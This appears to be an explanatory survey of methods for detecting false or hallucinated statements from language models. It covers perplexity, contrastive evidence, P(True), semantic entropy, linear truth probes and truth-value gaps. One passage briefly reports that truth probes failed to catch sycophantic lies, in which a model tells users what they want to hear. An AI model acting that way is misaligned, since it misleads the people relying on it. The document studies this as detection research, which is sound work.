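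Evidence helped most on FEVER, a set of claims that people made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Half of the claims in the test were supported. With 50 labelled claims, the largest version of GPT-2 classified 73.7% correctly with evidence and 56.7% without it. On scientific claims about Covid-19, the figures were 78.2% and 73.4%. On claims from PolitiFact, accuracy with evidence was 72.8%, which is worse than the 77.4% we would get by calling every claim unsupported. (The method did beat that rule on a measure that gives both classes equal weight.)

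Negation was a problem here too. Lee and colleagues added a negated version of every Covid-19 claim, so that exactly half of the claims were supported. With two labelled claims, the accuracy of the smallest GPT-2 fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, hardly better than guessing. The perplexities of a claim and its negation differed by 122 on average, so negation did affect the scores, but the unsupported claim often had the lower perplexity.

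A current model would probably use the evidence better than GPT-2. But the score is still a perplexity, so a supported claim in unusual words can score worse than an unsupported one in familiar words. And because the score measures agreement with the evidence, a false passage can make a false claim less surprising.

### A claim after "true" and after "false"

Srey and colleagues compute the probability of the same claim after two different introductions, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". They call the difference between the two log probabilities contrastive factual evidence.

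We want the probability that a claim is true given its words, but a language model supplies the probability of words given an introduction. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let *C* be 1 if the claim *y* is true and 0 if it is false, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of true and false claims among those we are checking. Then

$$P(C{=}1 \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid C{=}1)\,\pi_1}{P(y \mid C{=}1)\,\pi_1 + P(y \mid C{=}0)\,\pi_0}.$$

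Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

$$P(C{=}1 \mid y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E + \alpha)}}, \qquad E = \ln\frac{P(y \mid C{=}1)}{P(y \mid C{=}0)}, \qquad \alpha = \ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}.$$

*E* is the evidence from the claim itself, and *α* is what we knew before reading it. Nobody knows the two probabilities in *E*, so Srey and colleagues instead use the probabilities the model assigns after each of the two introductions.

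Suppose a claim of six tokens has a log probability of −12.0 after "true" and −13.2 after "false". Then *E* is 1.2. If true and false claims are equally common, *α* is 0 and the claim's probability of being true is 0.77. By default, Srey and colleagues also divide *E* by the number of tokens, which gives 0.2 here and a probability of 0.55. Without this step, long claims could get extreme scores. However, the division pulls scores towards 0.5, and the result no longer follows Bayes' rule exactly.

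"Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau" has a low likelihood because people seldom write about Palau. That should lower its probability after both introductions by about the same factor, so the factor cancels when we compare them. The model's errors can cancel in the same way. If the model underestimates both log probabilities by 3, they become −15.0 and −16.2, and *E* is still 1.2.

Srey and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the errors in each log probability across claims, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two errors. If the errors have equal means and equal spreads, and we know the share of true claims, then

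$$\text{calibration error} \le \frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

The theorem uses a root-mean-square version of calibration error. Its proof relies on the slope of the curve that converts *E* + *α* into a probability. The slope never exceeds 1/4, so an error in *E* produces an error at most a quarter as large in the probability. With *s* = 1, the bound is 0.35 when the two errors are unrelated, 0.11 when *ρ* = 0.9 and 0.04 when *ρ* = 0.99. The theorem doesn't determine how large *ρ* is in a real model.

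The experiment used 12 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The short statements covered topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, with translations into every language. The table gives the AUROC of three scores. Normalised P(True) comes from asking the model directly whether the statement is true.

| Language | Perplexity | Normalised P(True) | Contrastive evidence |
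|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| French | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| German | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Italian | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Portuguese | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Thai | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Contrastive evidence beat perplexity in every language, but in Hindi and Thai it was not far above guessing. Most of its advantage comes from comparing the claim's probability after "true" with its probability after "false". On average, the first alone had an AUROC of 0.63 and the second alone had 0.60. Using five differently worded pairs of introductions instead of one raised the AUROC of the difference from 0.67 to 0.69.

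The contrastive score also had the lowest average calibration error of the methods tested, at 0.115, but a score based on sequence likelihood was better calibrated in six of the eight languages. The contrastive score had the lowest average because its error was only about 0.06 in Hindi and Thai. Its error in those languages was low partly because its scores stayed close to 0.5, the share of true statements.

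Calibration error also rose, from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes, when Srey and colleagues varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90% but still assumed that half were false. Giving every claim 0.5 when 90% are true would produce the same error. Setting *α* correctly reduced the error to as little as 0.04 without changing the order of the claims. When 90% of claims are true, *α* is ln 9, or about 2.2, which moves the example above from 0.55 to 0.92. Setting *α* this way requires knowing the share of true claims, which someone checking a new model's answers usually doesn't know.

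Post-training weakened both methods. The contrastive score's average AUROC was 0.74 on base models, 0.68 on post-trained ones, and 0.65 on post-trained ones when the text was formatted as a chat. For normalised P(True), which asks the model directly, the figures were 0.78, 0.75 and 0.55. P(True) therefore worked better on plain text, and the two methods have equal averages in the table only because P(True) worked so badly in the chat format.

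The sum of the two log probabilities measures fluency, or how expected the claim is in general, and their difference measures the evidence. Srey and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-4B to match its scores for Hindi statements to its scores for the English translations. Matching only the difference raised the Hindi AUROC from 0.57 to 0.71, while matching both log probabilities left it at 0.57. In German, matching the difference raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.87, and matching both lowered it to 0.76. These results are good evidence that the difference contains most of the useful information.

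The contrastive score should also help with some misconceptions. Text that introduces a statement as false often quotes a popular mistake, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could be likely after both introductions but more likely after "false". If the model has learned the mistake as a fact, the sentence will be more likely after "true". The experiment didn't test popular misconceptions separately.

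### Asking the model whether an answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer, and two options for judging that answer, (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to A. The normalised version divides this by the total probability of both options, so if A has a probability of 0.3 and B has 0.1, the score is 0.75.

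Every answer gets its score from the same single token, so length and rare words don't themselves lower the score. Fluency can affect it only indirectly, if the wording influences the model's judgment.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, which are now outdated. The largest was well calibrated when it judged answers written by people, but its own answers were harder to judge. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) for these was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

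Seeing five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them helped the model on short questions, but less on computer code and mathematical problems. Post-training made the probabilities on multiple-choice questions far too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected this on three tests by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities. With two options, a probability of 0.95 becomes about 0.76.

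Models can still be confident in false statements. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected a model's confidence in statements from machine-written biographies. Its confidence was at least 0.9 for 65% of the true statements and 32% of the false ones. If true and false statements are equally common, a statement with a score this high has a probability of only 0.65/(0.65 + 0.32), or 0.67, of being true.

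Hou and colleagues try to correct such mistakes by having the model generate related claims and judge them too. In one example, a model judged it true that water at the top of Mount Everest freezes at −40°C, but also that low pressure affects the boiling point and not the freezing point. The method treats the model's scores as noisy evidence and chooses the verdict that best fits all of them.

Suppose the model scores both a statement and a claim that contradicts it at 0.9 or higher. If the statement is true, the contradicting claim must be false, and false claims score this high 32% of the time. If the statement is false, the method assumes that the contradicting claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the claim scores this high 48.5% of the time. The contradiction therefore multiplies the odds that the statement is true by 0.32/0.485, or 0.66, which lowers its probability from 0.67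 to 0.57. A second contradicting claim with the same score lowers it to 0.47.

With GPT-3.5, this raised the AUROC of the model's judgments from 0.76 to 0.79 on each of two datasets with many scientific statements, and from 0.73 to 0.81 on biographies. SelfCheckGPT, a simpler method that samples further answers and looks for conflicts with the original, reached 0.83 on biographies. Checking related claims helps when the model's mistakes are scattered. If the model has learned several false claims that support each other, checking one against the others will make it look more credible.

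### Ten answers and three meanings

Semantic entropy depends on whether a model keeps giving answers with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those that entail each other. "It's Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" belong together because, as answers to the same question, each follows from the other. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group *k*, then

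$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

(A version for models with visible token probabilities weights the answers by those probabilities.) Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and six of the ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

$$0.6 \times 0.74 + 0.3 \times 1.74 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

If we counted each wording separately and all ten were different, the entropy would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The table compares this with two other cases.

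| Ten answers, all worded differently | Entropy of wordings | Entropy of meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 3.32 | 1.30 |
| 10 Canberra | 3.32 | 0 |
| 10 Sydney | 3.32 | 0 |

The method was designed for cases like the second row, because grouping removes variation in wording that is unrelated to doubt about the answer. In the third row, the model is consistently wrong and gets the same score as when it is consistently right.

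More samples would not solve this problem. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 and "Canberra" 0.05, all ten samples will be "Sydney" about 60% of the time. With thousands of samples, the semantic entropy would settle at about 0.29 bits, which is still low. More samples give a more precise estimate of the model's distribution over answers, but the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with consistent errors learned from training data. They aim to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes a similar wrong one.

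Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. In the first row, "Canberra" and "Sydney" both get 1.30 bits. We can therefore use it to detect that the model is unsure, but not to decide which answer to reject.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. One model was asked when a television service launched, and it answered "1998" in one reply and "1 October 1998" in others. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer, though whether the difference matters depends on why someone asked.

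Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for the entropy of wordings. In *OpenHalDet*, however, it did worse than perplexity. The tests differ in several ways, but answer length may be important. Farquhar and colleagues used full-sentence answers, which have more irrelevant variation in wording than short phrases do, so grouping them by meaning removes more of it.

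### Combining token and meaning signals

Token probabilities may still indicate uncertainty when sampled answers agree. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested ways of combining token probabilities with agreement between samples on seven datasets and four models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. They usually sampled ten answers to each question. Among questions that the models answered falsely, the share whose samples were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts. Standard semantic entropy is 0 in these cases.

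These shares may overstate how often models repeat the same error, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of checking whether each entailed the other. Two answers that differ only in a year or an amount can have nearly identical representations even though they can't both be true.

The combined methods work in different ways:

- TopK adds the average token entropy of the sampled answers to the variance of their mean log probabilities.
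- CoCoA multiplies an answer's surprisal by its average difference in meaning from the other samples. If all the samples agree, the product is 0, however unsure the model was of individual tokens.
- The gated method uses semantic entropy when the answers form several groups, and a trained classifier of token features when they form one.
- The stacked method trains a classifier on both kinds of signal for every question.

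Token signals recovered some of what semantic entropy missed. When all the samples fell into one group, TopK was typically higher for false answers than for true ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these false answers, depending on the dataset, had a lower TopK score than the median true answer, so they were both consistent across samples and confident by this measure.

The stacked method came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons, CoCoA in seven and TopK in five. On GPT-5.4, the best method for each dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81. These figures are higher than a user could expect, because they come from picking the best method after seeing the results. Each dataset had at most 200 questions, and on every one the best method's confidence interval overlapped with that of at least one other method.

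Some signals still depend on the form of the answer. On SQuAD, a reading test with short answers, response length separated true answers from false ones better than any other feature. Disagreement between answers doesn't always indicate an error. One ambiguous question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the benchmark accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

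### What the scores cost

In the table, we assume we already have an answer to check. A "pass" means running existing text through the model once, which takes much less compute than generating new text.

| Score | Extra work for each answer | Does fluency still affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly likely ratio | One or two passes | Much less, though very rare wordings can distort it |
| Perplexity given evidence | One pass, after someone has found the evidence | Yes |
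| Contrastive evidence | Ten passes, or two with a single pair of introductions | Much less, if its effects cancel |
| P(True) | One pass; more if the model first samples other answers | Only through the model's verdict |
| Checking related claims | Many generated claims and judgments | Only through the model's verdicts |
| Semantic entropy | About ten generated answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Hardly, if the grouping is right |
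| Combined signals | About ten generated answers | Yes, through the token probabilities |

The evidence method also needs a few labelled claims to set its threshold, and the gated and stacked methods need labelled answers from the intended task. If a provider hides token probabilities, we can't compute the first three scores. We can still estimate semantic entropy by counting the sampled answers in each group, and P(True) by asking the model several times whether the answer is true and taking the share of "true" replies.

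## Whether models register truth, falsehood and the cases between

Perplexity, P(True) and semantic entropy all depend on what a model outputs or how probable its outputs are. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also examine the computation behind those outputs. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 2 7B, for example, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. Whether a text is true might affect these numbers even when it has little effect on the text's probability.

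### How a probe works

To train a probe for truth, researchers run statements with known truth values through the model, usually record the activations at the last token, and fit a small classifier to the labels. The model itself doesn't change. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

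Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. One way to find them is to subtract the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (3, 2) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The weights are then (2, 1). The point halfway between the averages has a weighted sum of 5.5, so we set *b* to −5.5. A new statement with activations (2, 3) has a weighted sum of 7 and a score of 0.82, so the probe classifies it as true.

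A probe can also succeed by detecting likelihood instead of truth if the true statements in its training data are more likely than the false ones.

### Early evidence for a truth signal

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks as probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using 6,084 sentences about six topics, such as cities and animals. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 83% for Llama 2 7B and 71% for an older model, OPT-6.7B, compared with about 50% for guessing. For OPT, comparing a sentence's probability after "It is true that" and after "It is false that" was only 56% accurate.

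They also compared the probe's scores with sentence likelihoods on a few chosen examples:

| Sentence | Truth value | Likelihood | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | false | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | true | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |
| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | false | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.08 |
| Jennifer Aniston is a female person | true | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.64 |
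| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | false | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | true | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.71 |

In each pair, the false sentence is at least 400 times as likely as the true one, but the probe scores the true one higher. (The misspelling of "Durant" makes the last sentence extremely unlikely.) Hand-picked examples can show that likelihood and the probe rank some sentences differently, but not how often this happens.

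Marks and Tegmark tested more directly whether truth probes only detect likelihood. They made a control set of 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to separate these two groups did well on plain statements about Spanish words, where true statements tend to be likelier, but worse than chance on sets where false statements tend to be likelier, such as sets of negated statements. A probe that works on both kinds of set must use something besides likelihood.

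Probes trained on truth also transferred between very different subjects. Marks and Tegmark trained some only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding "smaller than" sentences. In the two larger Llama 2 models, these probes correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether shared wording could explain this, using a classifier given only the words. It was 49% accurate, compared with 97% for the probes.

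### Changing the model's verdict

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark followed each statement with "This statement is:" and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They then added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and measured the difference again. An effect of 0 means that the average difference for false statements did not change, and 1 means that it rose to the average for true statements. If the averages are −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the first to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79.

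In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction found by subtracting averages had an effect of 0.85 on false statements. Subtracting it from true statements had the opposite effect, with a size of 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression, another way to fit a linear probe, had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified statements about equally well.

These interventions are less conclusive than they seem, because a direction from the control set of likely and unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. The test used Spanish words, for which likelihood and truth are almost perfectly correlated, so changing either could have produced the result. The transfer experiments are better evidence that truth and likelihood are separate signals. But all the statements were uncontroversial, so neither kind of experiment can distinguish truth from what people commonly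 believe.

### Why training might produce a truth signal

Nobody trains a base model to label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why it would have a direction for truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that it learns one because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to write next that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first falsehood can better predict what follows.

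The evidence comes from labelled events in 2,913 news articles. About 2.1% of the events were marked as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would be if the false labels were spread at random. However, such a label normally means that the article presents the event as not having happened, as in "the bomb did not explode". That sentence may be true, so the clustering only weakly supports the hypothesis.

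The toy model is more informative. Each training example contains a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. When there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is reduces the average surprisal of the last token by

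$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a truth signal to develop.

The signal comes from comparing a remembered attribute with the one in the text. Once the model has memorised that Paris goes with France, it combines the remembered country with the one in the text, using opposite signs. They largely cancel if they match, and more remains if they don't. The model then rescales its activations to a standard length. This turns the difference in size into one that a linear probe can detect, and it makes the next prediction more confident after a correct attribute.

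In a one-layer model trained on data in which 99% of examples were correct, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 batches, and the truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two stages, though Ravfogel and colleagues had grouped true sentences together and false sentences together.

Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, assigned the right answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the activations partly reversed this drop. These results fit the hypothesis, but don't establish that the signal arose in the same way as in the toy model.

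In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that usually appears with the subject in training. A signal of this kind would classify a popular misconception as true if the model had learned it as the usual answer. The signal could still differ from sentence likelihood, because it compares attributes and doesn't depend on how long the sentence is or how rare its subject is.

### Negation, context and lies

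Probes often fail when statements change form. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well. Early layers seem to register something like the association between Paris and France, which later layers combine with "not".

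The same thing can happen without the word "not". According to *How High Is 0.6?*, a probe trained on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" ones was right 7% of the time in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 55% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter one. A classifier that saw only the words was wrong every time. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned which numbers go first in a true "larger than" sentence. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and switching data sources also caused probes to fail on medical questions, though switching between formal and informal language mostly didn't.

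Irrelevant context can also change a probe's score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed a premise before the statement they were probing. The premise "Four children are playing in some water" raised the score of "The children are wet", as it should. But for many probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters changed the score about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced the average effect of irrelevant ones only to between about 40% and 80% of the effect of relevant ones.

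*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them. A probe for truth may therefore need examples from each situation where it will be used.

### Statements that models write themselves

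Azaria and Mitchell's false statements were often absurd. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original results, then made the test harder by keeping only false statements whose perplexity was at most 10% above that of the true version. Many had a lower perplexity than the true version. With Llama 2 7B, probes trained on the original data fell from 83% to about 74% accuracy at the best layer, and probes trained on the new data reached 77%. This is good evidence for a signal besides likelihood, because perplexity could hardly have helped the probes.

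The probes did much worse on the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues asked each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly about half the time. Average accuracy was between 55% and 60%, even for probes trained on such answers. The test is deliberately difficult, because it leaves out every question that the model reliably gets right or wrong. The probe must also tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, which semantic entropy can't do.

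Azaria and Mitchell had already seen a milder version of this problem. On 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, their probes were 56% to 64% accurate and classified roughly 70% of the sentences as true. When they used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to between 65% and 71%.

Probes can also learn shortcuts from models' answers, such as treating longer answers as false. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed these shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was right. A long wrong answer followed by "False" has the same label as a short correct one followed by "True", so the probe can't predict the label from length alone.

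They trained these probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 on one test set and from 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. Ordinary probes did worse in five of the six comparisons. In two of the three models, though, they did better on the original questions, as we would expect if they used shortcuts. The two methods also take activations from different tokens, which could explain some of the gap. Even the improved AUROCs are no higher than many of those for perplexity on question answering, so a separate truth signal doesn't guarantee a better detector.

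### True, false or neither for the model

Most probes have only two classes, so they must place every statement somewhere between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this misrepresents statements about which a model has no information. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge sufficiently supports it, false if that knowledge sufficiently supports its negation, and neither if both lack enough support. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would be neither for a model whose training text never mentioned Bissau.

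They criticise two-way probes on three grounds:

- Truth and falsehood needn't be opposite ends of one line.
- The labels reflect what people know, which may differ from what the model has learned. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model has little information or that the probe works badly.
- The last token may not be the best place to look. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can make the statement true or false.

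The datasets contain about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About 6,250 of these use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and count as neither true nor false because no model could have learned about them.

The method, called sAwMIL, handles three classes: true, false and neither. For each class, it searches all the tokens for those that best separate that class from the other two, then trains a linear classifier on them. It combines the three classifiers' scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A further step uses labelled examples to produce a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time. If the set is "true or neither", the probe is uncertain between the two.

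Across 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method classified statements better than two-way probes and transferred better between subjects. The two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent, scoring 1.93 on a measure that is 1 when both lie on a single line and 2 when they are fully independent.

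That doesn't prove that truth and falsehood lie on separate lines for familiar statements. The "true" classifier has to separate true statements from both false and invented ones, so its direction will partly reflect what is distinctive about invented names. The third signal may likewise reflect only that a name is unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need checking against more natural examples of missing knowledge.

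Their "neither" is also different from vagueness. *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) gives the example of "Ethel is short". If Ethel is a borderline case, her height is near the border between short and not short, but we learn nothing about her height from the fact that nobody knows whether the sentence is true.

### When three hearts out of five are red

A plural sentence can fall into a truth-value gap, where it is neither true nor false, even when all the facts are known. An example is "the patients improved" when only half did. In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 100 such scenarios, including one with five hearts, of which three are red and two aren't. The models had to label "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" as true, false or neither. Both sentences fall into the gap, and adults often judge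 them to be neither.

On average, the models labelled both sentences "neither" in only 5% of scenarios, and no model exceeded 15%. They labelled both "false" in 38% of scenarios. They labelled the positive sentence "neither" 40% of the time, but labelled the negative one "neither" only 8% of the time and "false" 84% of the time. The models rarely got the facts wrong, since they were almost always right about "All the hearts were red" and "Not all the hearts were red".

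Labelling both sentences false isn't a contradiction if "The hearts weren't red" means that none were. The models' explanations often fit this reading. When the models reasoned step by step before calling the positive sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it as a claim about every member of the group. About half of their explanations for the negative sentence restated it as a claim that no member had the property. The models therefore seem to apply the usual conditions for truth, but to call a sentence false whenever it doesn't meet them.

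Explaining the rule for plurals in the prompt had very uneven results. Yi-1.5 recognised the gap in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, but Llama 3.1 labelled both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced average recognition to 1%, and asking the models to list each member first raised it to 14%.

The proportion of red hearts also affected the models' answers. Models accepted the positive sentence as true in 6% of cases when one member of the group had the property, 9% when about half did, and 25% when all but one did. But each heart was either clearly red or clearly not red, so this pattern isn't evidence that the models register degrees of truth. The experiment examined only the models' answers, and a probe might find a distinction in their activations that doesn't appear in those answers.

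### Borderline cases remain untested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a probe's score follows degrees of truth in borderline cases. Studies of truth probes usually avoid such cases. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, unambiguous statements, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose statements that anyone could verify without further context.

The line of 101 men would make a suitable test. Researchers could tell a model each man's height, probe its activations at the end of "He is tall", and compare the probe's scores with how readily people accept the sentence. A smooth decline in scores from man 0 to man 100 wouldn't be enough to show that the model registers degrees of truth, because its activations probably also contain information about height. A probe trained only on clearly tall and clearly short men could use that information to give intermediate scores to the men between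 them.

A better test would add a precise sentence about the same men, such as "He is taller than 175.2 cm". Its score should drop sharply between man 49, who is 175.5 cm, and man 50, who is 175 cm, while the score for "He is tall" should change gradually. The researchers could also withhold some of the heights from the model. If man 50 got a score of 0.5 for "He is tall" whether or not the model had his height, the score would not distinguish a borderline case from missing information.
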